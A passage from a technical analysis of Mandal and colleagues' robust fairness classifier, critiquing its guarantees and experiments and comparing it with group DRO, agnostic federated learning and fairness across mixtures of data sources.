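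The first inequality cannot be right as printed. Its minimum runs over the whole class $\mathcal{H}$, including classifiers that are accurate but very unfair, so it would mean that requiring fairness under every reweighting barely reduces accuracy. The proof instead compares $\hat h$ with $h^*$, the most accurate classifier that satisfies the fairness constraints. Theorem 1 requires the same comparison, up to a small tightening of the tolerance by $4\gamma_1$. The method therefore comes close in accuracy to the best classifier that is fair under every reweighting, but this does not establish how accurate that best classifier is.

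There is a second problem, with the number of rounds. Let $M$ be the largest possible loss on one example. The proof sets $T = 36n/\tau^2$, $B = 3M/\tau$ and $4\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = \tau/6$, where $\gamma_2$ is the spacing of the grid of group totals. Its bound on the excess loss is

$$2(2M+B)\sqrt{\frac{n}{T}} + 2B(4\gamma_1+\gamma_2)$$

and with those values it comes to $2M + \frac{2}{3}M\tau$. An excess of $2M$ is no guarantee at all, since the loss never exceeds $M$. The cause is that $B$ grows as the tolerance shrinks, and this cancels the gain from the extra rounds.

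The bound on the gap is about $2\tau$, as promised. Taking $T = 36n/\tau^4$ and making the grids finer in the same proportion (for $M = 1$) is enough to make the excess loss proportional to $\tau$ as well. Agarwal and colleagues' bound has the same fourth power once $B$ is of order $1/\tau$ and $\nu$ of order $\tau$, so this number of rounds is normal for the approach. For 1,280 examples and a tolerance of 0.1, the number of rounds rises from 4.6 million to about 460 million.

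The theorems also require the learner to solve its cost-sensitive problem exactly, which is NP-hard in general, so in practice it uses a heuristic. Both theorems apply only to reweightings of the training examples. Agarwal and colleagues also bound the error and unfairness on new people from the same population, with a margin that shrinks as each group's sample grows. Mandal and colleagues prove no such result, so their evidence about new people comes from experiments, even for an unchanged population.

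### The experiments

Mandal and colleagues used four data sets that are standard in fairness research, each with about 2,000 examples:

| Data set | Examples | Features | Label | Protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,020 | 98 | earns over $50,000 a year | gender |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 123 | high rate of violent crime | majority-white community or not |
| Law School | 1,823 | 17 | passes the bar exam | white or not |
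| COMPAS | 2,000 | not stated | reoffends | white or black |

Each example in Communities and Crime is a community rather than a person. Adult and Law School are balanced subsets of larger datasets; the full Adult dataset has over 48,000 records.

They split each data set at random five times, with 64 percent for training, 16 percent for choosing settings and 20 percent for testing, and averaged the results. They used logistic regression as the learner. They compared the method with four others: logistic regression with no fairness constraint, a method that reweights the data before training, Agarwal and colleagues' method, and a method that adjusts a finished classifier's decisions. None of these four is designed to be fair under more than one set of weights.

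To measure robustness, they searched for the reweighting of the test set that gave the largest gap, keeping group totals fixed and using $\varepsilon$ to limit how much the weights could change. At $\varepsilon = 0$, no weight can change, so this is the ordinary gap. As $\varepsilon$ rose, the robust classifier's gap grew more slowly than those of the other methods on most of the data sets, for both demographic parity and equalized odds.

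The robust classifier's fairness gap was less sensitive to moderate changes in the weights, but its accuracy on the unweighted test set fell by up to 5 to 10 percent. Without reweighting, it was about as fair as the other methods, except on COMPAS, where the gaps differed by up to 12 percent.

It isn't obvious what produced that robustness, because for demographic parity the test depends on very little. With the group totals fixed, the worst weights shift as much weight as the limits allow from rejected to accepted people in one group, and from accepted to rejected people in the other. If an ordinary yes-or-no classifier accepts a share $p$ of one group and $q$ of the other, its worst gap is

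$$|p-q| + \varepsilon\big(\min(p,1-p) + \min(q,1-q)\big)$$

The covariates and the labels don't appear in the formula. When $\varepsilon$ grows by 0.1, the gap grows by 0.1 for a classifier that accepts half of each group, but by only 0.02 for one that accepts a tenth. For a randomized classifier, the average distance of people's acceptance probabilities from their group's median replaces $\min(p,1-p)$. A method can therefore flatten its curve by accepting very few people, by accepting nearly everyone, or by giving people in the same group more similar chances of acceptance. The paper doesn't report acceptance rates, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed.

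### How far the theory covers the experiments

The experiments used settings far from those in the proof. The next table compares the two sets of settings for 1,280 training examples, a tolerance of 0.1 and a loss of at most 1.

| | Proof | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the fairness gap | any non-negative weights that sum to 1 | within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$ of uniform, group totals fixed |
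| Examples that carry the weights | training set | test set |
| Inner rounds, $T$ | 4.6 million | 5 for demographic parity, 10 for equalized odds |
| Total price, $B$ | 30 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Learner's step | exact solution | logistic regression |

Using five inner rounds instead of 4.6 million matters less than it may seem, since worst-case bounds are usually pessimistic and the full number is impractical anyway. Each outer round restarts the inner loop, so training with 100 to 2,000 outer rounds takes 500 to 10,000 fits of the learner with five inner rounds, and could take billions with 4.6 million. Still, five rounds leave little time for the swings between groups to average out, and they give the starting point a lot of influence. The printed algorithm starts with the classifier that rejects everyone, so with five rounds that classifier makes at least a fifth of all decisions.

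The value of $B$ is a bigger departure from the theory. The proof allows the gap to exceed the tolerance by at least $M/B$. With a maximum loss of 1 and $B$ no larger than 1, that margin is at least 1, and the gap can never be larger than 1. The fairness guarantee therefore would not rule out any gap in these experiments, however many rounds the program ran. The method may well work with a small $B$, and the test results suggest that it did something useful, but the theorem does not explain why.

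The theorem allows the data points to be reweighted freely, but the test covers only bounded reweightings. The graphs show only that the classifier's gap increases more slowly under mild reweightings, though someone who has just read the theorem might conclude that the gap was small under every reweighting. In the conference version of the paper, Mandal and colleagues warn that people could use such techniques to declare a classifier "fair" without thinking about what the criterion means or where the data came from.

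### Later work

Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023) object in *On the Fairness ROAD* that without a limit on the shape of the weights, training with this method can concentrate on a few points, which makes it unstable. The solution of the linear program supports their objection, since it puts all of a group's weight on one person.

Their own method also has an adversary, but this one predicts a person's group from the classifier's output. Training gives more weight to people whose group is easy to predict. The weights depend on the covariates and the group but not on the label, and they average 1 within each group so that group proportions stay fixed. A penalty keeps the weights close to uniform. Removing it brings back the most extreme weights, while making it very strong reduces the method to ordinary fair training on the data as collected. On three data sets, the method produced smaller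 gaps within subgroups, such as age bands, than competing methods with the same overall gap.

Grari and colleagues also list Mandal and colleagues' method among those restricted to linear models. That fits the experiments, which used logistic regression, but the algorithm accepts any cost-sensitive learner. Grari and colleagues also describe the weights in the theory as subject to a maximum perturbation, but that limit applies only in the test.

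Mandal and colleagues suggested extending their approach to populations within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data. Ehyaei and colleagues studied such populations in 2025. Instead of using a linear program to search for weights, they derive an explicit rule for moving people's features to produce the worst population within that distance. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) also trains on reweighted data, but it places the fairness constraints on the training weights, whereas Mandal and colleagues constrain the classifier and let an adversary choose the weights. It offers no formal guarantee about the final classifier's behaviour. No independent replication of Mandal and colleagues' 2020 experiments appears to have been published.

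## What robust fairness costs in accuracy, and why

In experiments, Mandal and colleagues' robust classifier lost up to 5 to 10 percent in accuracy on the unweighted test data. The definitions of robust fairness imply some loss for any algorithm. If the weights can vary freely, the implied loss is much larger than the loss measured in the experiments.

### Free weights leave almost no room

A person's score is their chance of acceptance, which is always 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no classifier. When the weights can be chosen freely, the worst parity gap is the highest score in one group minus the lowest score in the other. If that gap is at most $\tau$, the scores of two members of the same group can differ by at most $2\tau$, because both are within $\tau$ of any score in the other group. All the scores in the training data therefore lie in an interval of width $2\tau$.

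At any tolerance below 1, a yes-or-no classifier must either accept everyone or reject everyone. A randomized classifier is slightly less constrained. If half the training examples have a positive label, its best strategy is to give those people the highest acceptance probability allowed and everyone else the lowest, which makes it right at most $0.5 + \tau$ of the time. At a tolerance of 0.1, even a classifier that knew every label could not exceed 60 percent accuracy. In the four-cell population, where a classifier sees only group and stratum, the limit is 53 percent, compared with 80 percent for the best unconstrained classifier.

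The robust loss lowers accuracy further. At $\tau = 0$ everyone has the same score $c$. The adversary can put the weight on people with positive labels, for an expected error of $1-c$, or on people with negative labels, for an error of $c$. The worst-case error is smallest at $c = 1/2$, so the solution to the training problem is a coin flip. If 70 percent of the labels are negative, rejecting everyone would be right 70 percent of the time and the coin flip 50 percent. Robust training can thus produce a classifier less accurate than always predicting the more common label.

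For equalized odds, the same argument applies separately to each true label, provided both groups contain both labels. The gap is zero under every weighting only if everyone with the same true label gets the same score. Four yes-or-no classifiers meet this condition on the sample: the two constant ones, the one that gets every label right, and the one that gets every label wrong. Averaging the true positive and false positive gaps, as Mandal and colleagues do, doesn't allow any other yes-or-no classifiers unless the tolerance is at least 0.5.

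Equalized odds is more lenient when no two people with the same covariates and group have different labels, since it then permits a perfect classifier. If such a pair exists, the classifier must give both people the same score, and only constant scores satisfy the constraint under every weighting. Every cell of the four-cell population contains such pairs. A real data set with a hundred columns may contain none, so a flexible learner could memorize the labels and satisfy the constraint under every weighting of the training data, but this would not show how it treats people outside the data.

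### What bounded weights do to the gap

The picture changes with bounded weights and fixed group totals, as in the robustness test. The earlier formula for yes-or-no classifiers is a special case of a more general one. Let $\mu_a$ be the mean score in group $a$, and let $D_a$ be the mean absolute distance of the group's scores from their median. For two groups $a$ and $b$, the worst parity gap is

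$$|\mu_a - \mu_b| + \varepsilon\,(D_a + D_b)$$

To prove it, write each weight as $w_i = (1 + \varepsilon t_i)/n$, with $t_i$ between $-1$ and $1$. Because the group's total is fixed, its $t_i$ sum to zero. The weighted acceptance rate of a group with $n_a$ members is then

$$R_w(a) = \mu_a + \frac{\varepsilon}{n_a}\sum_{i \in G_a} t_i h_i = \mu_a + \frac{\varepsilon}{n_a}\sum_{i \in G_a} t_i (h_i - m_a)$$

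where $m_a$ is the group's median score. Subtracting the median changes nothing, since the $t_i$ sum to zero. No $t_i$ exceeds 1 in size, so the last term is at most $\varepsilon D_a$. The adversary reaches that value by setting $t_i = 1$ above the median and $t_i = -1$ below it, and using the people exactly at the median to make the sum zero. Reversing the signs lowers the rate by the same amount. The weights in one group don't restrict those in the other, so the adversary can raise the higher rate and lower the lower one at the same time.

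For yes-or-no decisions, $D$ is the smaller of the acceptance rate and the rejection rate. If a classifier accepts half of each group and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the worst gap is $0.2 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.2$, as in the eight-person example. If it accepts 30 percent of each group and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the worst gap is $0.5 \times (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$, which occurs when one group's acceptance rate rises to 0.45 and the other's falls to 0.15.

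Once the ordinary gap is zero, the classifier can become more robust only if its scores vary less within the groups. Better covariates or more training data don't help by themselves. Even a perfect predictor has a worst gap of $\varepsilon$ if half of each group has a positive label. To keep the worst gap at or below 0.1 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a yes-or-no classifier with equal acceptance rates must accept at most a quarter of each group or at least three quarters.

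In the four-cell population, a classifier's accuracy is 0.5 plus 0.3 times the difference between the upper and lower strata's scores, if that difference is the same in both groups. The worst gap is $\varepsilon$ times the same difference. This gives the highest accuracy available when the worst gap may not exceed 0.1:

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest difference between the strata's scores | Highest accuracy |
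|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 53% |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ robustness is free, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ it costs as much as under free weights.

Equalized odds is different because fixing a group's total weight does not fix the weight on each label within the group. Among people with $y=1$, the adversary can raise every accepted person to $1+\varepsilon$ times the uniform weight and lower every rejected person to $1-\varepsilon$, as long as the weights on people with $y=0$ can offset the change and keep the group's total fixed. This multiplies the odds of acceptance by $(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 1.5 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. For the accurate rule in the four-cell population, the true positive rates move from 0.8 to 0.86 in one group and 0.73 in the other, and the false positive rates move from 0.2 to 0.27 and 0.14. Both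 gaps are 0.13, compared with 0.2 for demographic parity.

Rates close to 0 or 1 barely change, so a more accurate classifier is also more robust on this measure. Robustness depends on the spread of scores among people with the same label, which accuracy reduces. Anyone free to choose between the two criteria therefore has a good reason to prefer equalized odds.

### Buying robustness with randomness

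The 65 percent classifier in the table uses the accurate rule half the time and flips a coin the other half. People in the upper stratum have a 75 percent chance of acceptance, and people in the lower stratum have a 25 percent chance. Randomizing narrows the spread without changing how many people the classifier accepts, but two identical applicants can get different decisions.

How much randomness helps depends on whether we measure the gap between the groups' overall acceptance rates, as in the formula above, or average the gaps of the individual classifiers on the list, as in Mandal and colleagues' definition. Suppose the list has two classifiers, each used with probability 0.5. One accepts applicants with odd file numbers, the other accepts those with even numbers, and half of each group has odd numbers. Everyone's chance of acceptance is 0.5, so $D = 0$ and no reweighting can create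 a gap in the overall rates. But a reweighting that puts more weight on odd numbers in one group and even numbers in the other gives both classifiers a gap of $\varepsilon$, so the average gap is also $\varepsilon$.

Groups experience the overall rates if a bank draws a new classifier for every applicant, but the gaps of the individual classifiers matter if it draws one and keeps it for a year. A majority vote over the list would produce a yes-or-no classifier again, and its robustness would depend only on how many people it accepts in each group. Mixing the accurate rule with the two constant classifiers works under both definitions, because constant classifiers have no gap under any weights.

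### The reviewers' objections

One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Mandal and colleagues' paper thought the drop in accuracy on Adult and COMPAS was too large. On these data sets, the robust classifier seemed no more accurate than one that always predicts the majority class, and perhaps less accurate. The reviewer also asked for a comparison with a classifier that is robust but has no fairness constraint.

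The reviewer's comparison with the majority class is probably mistaken for Adult. The balanced sample came from the code for *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), which lists an error rate of 0.50 for always predicting the majority class on its version of the data. The full data set is imbalanced, so the reviewer may have had its much higher majority rate in mind. For COMPAS, Mandal and colleagues drew a sample from the original data and don't mention balancing it, so the objection may hold there. They did not dispute the objection for either data set in their reply.

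In the reply's other comparison, robust training without any fairness constraint still lowered accuracy on Adult by about 8 percent. On COMPAS the drop was larger than with the constraint. Removing the constraint can reduce accuracy because both classifiers are trained to minimize the worst-case loss, not to maximize accuracy on the data as collected. The worst-case loss can be very pessimistic when labels are noisy.

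Most of the measured drop in accuracy on these two data sets may have come from the robust loss, with the fairness constraint adding little. This is consistent with the experiments' small penalties on the gap, which were too weak to enforce the constraint in theory. A classifier whose overall acceptance rates stayed within 0.1 of each other under free weights could not exceed about 60 percent accuracy on balanced training data. The 5 to 10 percent drop is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost by meeting the theorem's guarantee.

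Mandal and colleagues also argued in the reply that they had used a large set of weights, and that a small set centred on uniform weights would reduce accuracy less. The formula for bounded weights supports this.

Robust training also takes more computing time. In their reply, Mandal and colleagues reported that a full run took 30 to 40 minutes on a 2017 laptop, compared with about one minute for a standard fair classifier, though they had not optimized their code. The conference's summary of the reviews included a request to add the material from the reply to the paper. The published version describes the data splits and the settings they tried, but its discussion of the results omits the running times and the comparison without a fairness constraint.

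### Reweighting and measurement error

The same reviewer was most concerned about how reweighting relates to the faults in real data. The paper's introduction gives biased samples and noisy attributes as reasons for wanting robustness, and the reviewer asked how weights on whole examples could represent errors in attributes or labels.

Mandal and colleagues replied that reweighting handles under-representation because it can give the minority group more weight. They added that it also handles attribute errors that are similar across all attributes, as when people under-report everything, and that weighting each person-feature pair could handle more general errors. The reviewer accepted the first point, found the rest unclear, and raised the score from 5 to 6, adding that it would be fine to say the method covers under-representation but not measurement error.

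Reweighting doesn't seem to correct errors in attributes, because a weight changes how many times a record counts, not what it contains. If every income in the file is 10 percent too low, each person keeps the wrong income and the same decision under any weights. Reweighting can imitate the true population only if other people in the file happen to have the right values. Weighting pairs of person and feature would presumably change the features themselves, but that would be a different method with a different ambiguity set.

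Reweighting can do more about wrong labels than the exchange suggests. Suppose that in group 1's upper stratum of the four-cell population, 40 of the 200 people who should have a positive label are recorded as negative. The file then has 160 positives and 90 negatives. Multiplying the positives' weights by 1.25 and the negatives' by 0.56 restores the true 200 and 50, which is a bounded reweighting with $\varepsilon$ of about 0.44. This works because the cell contains both labels. If every row is unique, reweighting can remove a mislabelled person but can't correct the label.

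*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn, 2023) injects varying amounts of under-representation and label bias into the training data of existing fair classifiers and leaves the test data clean. Running the same experiment on a classifier trained on reweighted data could separate the two faults, and would answer the reviewer more directly than searching for bad weights on the test set.

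### When the loss might be worth accepting

Mandal and colleagues describe the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as inherent. For demographic parity, the formula supports this claim, at least when $\varepsilon$ is large enough for the constraint to bind.

The best argument for accepting lower accuracy is that accuracy on the training population may be the wrong thing to protect. If the labels reflect past discrimination, some of the lost accuracy is just agreement with biased records. A lender might also face a legal limit on the gap in acceptance rates that still applies when the mix of applicants changes, and a breach could cost more than some extra bad loans.

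The loss of accuracy also affects applicants. Of every thousand applicants in the four-cell population, 500 would repay. The accurate rule accepts 400 of them, along with 100 people who would default. The classifier with 65 percent accuracy accepts 325 who would repay and 175 who would default. It reduces the worst gap under a 20 percent change in the weights from 0.2 to 0.1, but the population that produces that worst gap may never occur.

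A change in the population may not restore the lost accuracy either. If only the sizes of the strata change, the accurate rule is still right for 80 percent of people in each stratum, and the randomized one for 65 percent. The trade looks poor unless there is a specific reason to expect the reweightings that the randomized rule guards against. The choice of $\varepsilon$ therefore matters a great deal, but Mandal and colleagues vary it in their tests without proposing a way to choose it.

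### Limits that the data collection could justify

Moving from uniform weights to any weights that $\varepsilon$ allows shifts at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the total weight, so $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is like replacing at most a tenth of the population with other people already in the records.

The easiest case is a random sample from a known population. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) places a limit $K$ on the difference between the average of the people sampled and the average of those left out. It uses the sampling design to calculate, before anyone draws the sample, the probability that the difference stays within $K$. One can choose $\varepsilon$ similarly. If a classifier accepts half of a group and the sample contains 500 of its members, the usual 95 percent margin on the acceptance rate is about 0.044, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.09$.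 With 50 members, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.28. A small group therefore needs a wider limit than a large one. The proof above allows this if $\varepsilon_a D_a + \varepsilon_b D_b$ replaces the second term.

Most datasets are not random samples. People choose whether to apply for loans or answer surveys, and their reasons may be related to the outcome. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) derives the limits on the weights from a model of how people enter the data. In one version, no kind of person is more than $\Gamma$ times or less than $1/\Gamma$ times as likely as average to enter, so the weights lie between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ times the uniform weight.

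Knowledge about sampling tends to come as ratios of this kind, which don't fit well into a symmetric range of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. If $\Gamma = 2$ within each group, the weights run from half to twice the uniform weight. A symmetric range that includes a doubling needs $\varepsilon = 1$, which also lets the adversary give some people zero weight. For a classifier that accepts half of each group, the worst gap in acceptance rates is 0.5 under the ratio limit and 1 under the symmetric one.

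Sahoo and colleagues prefer another version, in which observed covariates may affect selection to any degree and $\Gamma$ limits only the variation that the covariates leave unexplained. They argue that $\Gamma$ can then usually be smaller. Their main example is an online US health survey that overestimated anxiety and depression compared with a telephone survey. If the online survey has too few people without a college education, ordinary weights can correct for this when the population's make-up is known. But respondents may also differ in ways that the survey doesn't record, such as their psychological characteristics.

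They also show that, under a limit on all the weights together, robust training can fail to adjust some predictions for possible bias in the sample. In their example, the outcome is plus or minus 4 for one kind of person and plus or minus 10 for another, and the positive value has a probability of two thirds for both. Possible bias is a reason to shrink both predictions towards zero. Robust training never changes the first prediction and shrinks only the second, where errors are largest. For some values of $\Gamma$, the second prediction falls below the first, although it would be higher without robust training.

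A classifier's decision depends only on the covariates and perhaps the group, so if the distribution of covariates within each group of the target is known, the acceptance rates are known too. Unexplained selection can't change those rates, but it can still change the true and false positive rates. With good population data, someone concerned about demographic parity may therefore need no robustness to selection, while someone concerned about equalized odds still has to choose a $\Gamma$.

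Usually fewer facts are available, such as a response rate and some census averages. In *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested how useful such facts are with UK Biobank, a health study with more than 500,000 participants and a response rate of 5.5 percent. They allowed people's chances of taking part to range from 1 percent to 100 percent, which, given the response rate, implies weights between 0.055 and 5.5 times the average. These limits would hardly restrict the adversary, because if they applied in both groups, a classifier that accepted half of each could still have a parity gap of almost 0.95.

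Tudball and colleagues used further information to greatly narrow their estimate of how much staying in school until 16 raised a person's chance of earning over £31,000 a year. They used a logistic model of who takes part. With only the limits on participation, the effect could be anywhere from -151 to 269 percentage points, which includes impossible values. Adding the response rate, the share of men in the population and some assumptions about direction, such as that more education never makes people less likely to take part, narrowed the range to between 17.6 and 27 points, or between 0.3 and 45.6 after allowing for sampling error.

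The search for the worst parity gap can use the same kind of information, since a known average adds one more linear constraint on the weights. In the four-cell population, suppose a census shows that between 45 and 55 percent of each group is in the upper stratum. The accurate rule accepts exactly the people in the upper stratum, so its gap can't exceed 0.1. Guaranteeing that bound lowered accuracy by 15 points at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but here it requires no loss of accuracy.

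*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (2017) narrows such ranges by assuming something about the shape of the outcome's distribution, such as that it is a bell curve. This helps less with acceptance rates, because a yes-or-no decision has no shape to restrict. The assumption would have to be about the covariates instead, and Tudball and colleagues warn that shape assumptions become hard to justify in many dimensions.

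All these limits concern the difference between the records and the population they came from. A lender can't use them to predict how much the applicants will change in the next five years, and even a perfect random sample from this year can't justify a particular $\varepsilon$ to cover that change. Records from several past years or several branches would be better evidence, because they show how much the make-up of each group has varied.

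## Mixtures of groups and mixtures of data sources

The ambiguity set can also be a set of mixtures whose components are the records from different years or branches, with only their shares varying. The adversary then chooses a few shares instead of thousands of individual weights, so robustness should reduce accuracy less. However, if the components are the protected groups, this robustness does not improve demographic parity or equalized odds. If they are data sources, a classifier can be fair in every source and still be very unfair in a mixture of them.

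### Group sizes don't affect the gaps

Demographic parity compares acceptance rates within groups, and a group-proportion shift leaves the people within each group as they were. For a fixed classifier,

$$P_T(h=1 \mid a) = \sum_x P_T(x \mid a)\,h(x,a) = \sum_x P_S(x \mid a)\,h(x,a) = P_S(h=1 \mid a)$$

The same argument works for true and false positive rates, because $P(x \mid y,a)$ stays the same too. If group 1 of the four-cell population shrinks from 50 to 10 percent, a thousand people look like this:

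| Group | Stratum | People | With $y=1$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | upper | 450 | 360 | accept |
| 0 | lower | 450 | 90 | reject |
| 1 | upper | 50 | 40 | accept |
| 1 | lower | 50 | 10 | reject |

The classifier accepts 450 of 900 people in group 0 and 50 of 100 in group 1, so both acceptance rates are still 0.5. The true positive rates are 360/450 and 40/50, both 0.8, and the false positive rates are 90/450 and 10/50, both 0.2.

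Changing the proportions of the groups does not change an unfair classifier's parity gap. A classifier that accepts everyone in group 1 but only the upper stratum of group 0 has a gap of 0.5 before and after the change, although its overall acceptance rate falls from 0.75 to 0.55 and its accuracy rises from 65 to 77 percent. A constraint that limits the gap under every mixture of the groups is therefore equivalent to one that limits it on the training data.

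This holds only while the classifier stays fixed. If a bank always accepts the top 40 percent of applicants, its classifier can change with the applicant pool. Suppose 60 percent of group 0 and 20 percent of group 1 are in the upper stratum. With equal groups, the upper stratum is 40 percent of applicants, so the bank accepts all of it and the gap in acceptance rates is 0.4. If group 1 shrinks to 10 percent of applicants, the upper stratum grows to 56 percent. The bank can then accept only 71 percent of the stratum, and if it chooses at random within it, the gap falls to 0.29.

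The effect of a change in group sizes also depends on how a paper writes its fairness constraint. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate, which depends on group sizes. If two groups of equal size have acceptance rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the overall rate is 0.6 and each group is 0.2 away from it. If the first group instead makes up 90 percent of the population, the overall rate is 0.76 and the second group is 0.36 away. A classifier that met a tolerance of 0.2 in training, with equal groups, would violate it in use on the second population, even though the gap between the groups is still 0.4.

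A measured gap also becomes noisier as a group shrinks. With acceptance rates of one half, the 95 percent margin of error on the gap is about 0.06 for two groups of 500 and about 0.10 for groups of 900 and 100.

### Fairness as a stable acceptance rate

The overall acceptance rate does change with group sizes, and Taturyan and colleagues build their 2026 definition of fairness on it. If group 1 has share $\pi$ and the groups' acceptance rates are $r_0$ and $r_1$, the overall rate is

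$$r_0 + \pi\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

The overall acceptance rate is a straight line in $\pi$, and the parity gap is the size of its slope. If a classifier accepts 80 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1, the overall rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as group 1's share of the population grows from 0 to 100 percent. The classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly when the line is flat. For equal opportunity, they vary the groups' shares among people with positive labels, and the overall true positive rate replaces the acceptance rate.

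The training method fits logistic regressions to versions of the data with different group shares. It then averages the resulting classifiers to keep the overall rate near a chosen target, such as the average prediction of an unconstrained classifier, across a range of shares. For every share in that range, the rate provably stays within a margin of the target that shrinks as the sample grows and the constraint tightens.

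They call changes in group shares "the primary driver of deployment bias in practice", but such changes alone can't alter a fixed classifier's parity gap. Their guarantee adds control over the overall acceptance rate. An ordinary parity constraint already keeps that rate fairly steady. For example, if the gap is 0.02 and group 1's share falls from 50 to 10 percent, the rate moves by 0.008. In their experiments, the competing methods often stayed far from the target rate even when their own rate barely changed, which isn't surprising, since those methods don't constrain the rate's level.

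On the Adult income data, the new method lost more accuracy than its competitors when the parity gap had to be small. Under equal opportunity, all the methods were within half a percentage point of each other. When classifiers trained on Californians were applied to 11 other states, the new method's rate stayed closest to the target but still varied with the states' racial make-up. Taturyan and colleagues' explanation is that the states differ in more than their group shares.

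### Training for the worst-off group

Group sizes affect overall accuracy too. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, protects it by solving

$$\min_h \max_{q} \sum_a q_a L_a(h)$$

where $L_a$ is the average loss in group $a$ and the shares $q_a$ sum to 1. For a given classifier, the sum is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With error rates of 10 and 30 percent, an even split gives 20 percent, a 10/90 split gives 28 percent, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the second group. Minimizing the worst case over all mixtures therefore means minimizing the worst-off group's loss. Whatever the group sizes turn out to be, the overall loss can't be higher than that.

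Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so the adversary has no worst-off group to emphasize, and the network still does badly on new examples from some groups. Stronger regularization or early stopping raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

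A classifier can have a low loss in every group and still have a large fairness gap. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and the classifier misclassifies 20 percent of each group. If all the mistakes in group 0 are acceptances of people who would default, and all the mistakes in group 1 are rejections of people who would repay, the classifier accepts 70 percent of group 0 and 30 percent of group 1. The parity gap is 0.4, and so are the gaps in true and false positive rates. Group DRO doesn't penalize these gaps, because the two groups have equal losses.

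### Agnostic federated learning

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train a shared model without handing over their records. The standard approach minimizes the loss on all the clients' data together, so a client with more records counts for more. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, object that this mix may not reflect who will use the model. Whether a phone takes part in training can depend on whether it is charging. They propose minimizing the worst loss over all mixtures of the clients' distributions. This problem has the same form as group DRO, with clients in place of groups, so the worst mixture for any given model is again a single client.

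"Agnostic Federated Learning" shows with an example that training on pooled data can work badly even when the data is unlimited. Everyone has the same covariates. In source 1 every label is positive, and in source 2 half are. Trained on equal amounts of both, the model predicts a positive label with probability 3/4, and its cross-entropy loss (a penalty for giving the true label a low probability) is 0.84 on source 2. The agnostic solution predicts 1/2, which cuts that loss to 0.69 but raises the loss on source 1 from 0.29 to 0.69, so the average over the two sources gets worse. That may be a reasonable trade-off if the model could end up being used only on source 2, and a poor one otherwise.

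Small clients are also a problem. The sampling error in the bound on a mixture's loss depends on

$$\sum_k \frac{\lambda_k^2}{m_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is client $k$'s share of the mixture and $m_k$ is its number of records. If a bank contributes 100 of 10,000 records, the mixture that consists only of that bank has the sampling error of 100 records. Mohri and colleagues suggest penalizing mixtures that are far from the proportions in the data, or merging similar clients into larger components.

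They also apply the method with protected groups as the components and call this "good-intent fairness". It keeps training from sacrificing one group's accuracy for another's. They say it doesn't reduce bias in the training data, so if the records understate women's salaries, the model will learn to understate them too.

### Fair in every source, unfair in the mixture

With the loss, checking every source is enough, because the worst mixture is always a single source. For fairness gaps this shortcut fails. Suppose 90 percent of the people in source 1 belong to group $a$ and the classifier accepts 80 percent of each group there. In source 2, only 10 percent belong to group $a$ and the classifier accepts 20 percent of each group. The parity gap is zero in both sources. In an equal mixture, nine tenths of group $a$ come from source 1 and nine tenths of group $b$ from source 2, so the acceptance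 rates are

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

| Share of source 1 | Group $a$ accepted | Group $b$ accepted | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The worst mixture is in the middle, but even a modest change in the shares causes much of the unfairness. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can arise with an ordinary classifier, such as the usual rule of accepting the upper stratum, if that stratum contains 80 percent of each group in source 1 and 20 percent of each group in source 2. With the four-cell population's chances of a positive label, the equalized odds gaps are also zero in each source, but in the equal mixture the true positive and false positive gaps are both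 about 0.34.

Loss and fairness behave differently because a group's acceptance rate is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on the sources' shares. Changing the shares shifts the covariates of group $a$ as a whole, since more of its members now come from the source with the larger upper stratum.

Finding the worst mixture is still easy when there are few sources. Mandal and colleagues' search for the worst individual weights, with its grid of group totals and linear programs, works for the sources' shares too, and with fifty hospitals it has only fifty unknowns. (Du and colleagues' AgnosticFair takes another route and replaces source shares with weights on covariates.)

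### When fairness in every source carries over

Let $s_k(a)$ be the proportion of group $a$'s members who come from source $k$, and let $r_k(a)$ be the group's acceptance rate in that source. The difference between the groups in the mixture splits into two sums:

$$R(a) - R(b) = \sum_k s_k(a)\,\big[r_k(a) - r_k(b)\big] + \sum_k \big[s_k(a) - s_k(b)\big]\,r_k(b)$$

The first sum averages the differences within the sources. The second sum measures how concentrated one group is in the sources that accept more people. In the two-source example, the first is zero and the second is $0.8 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.48$.

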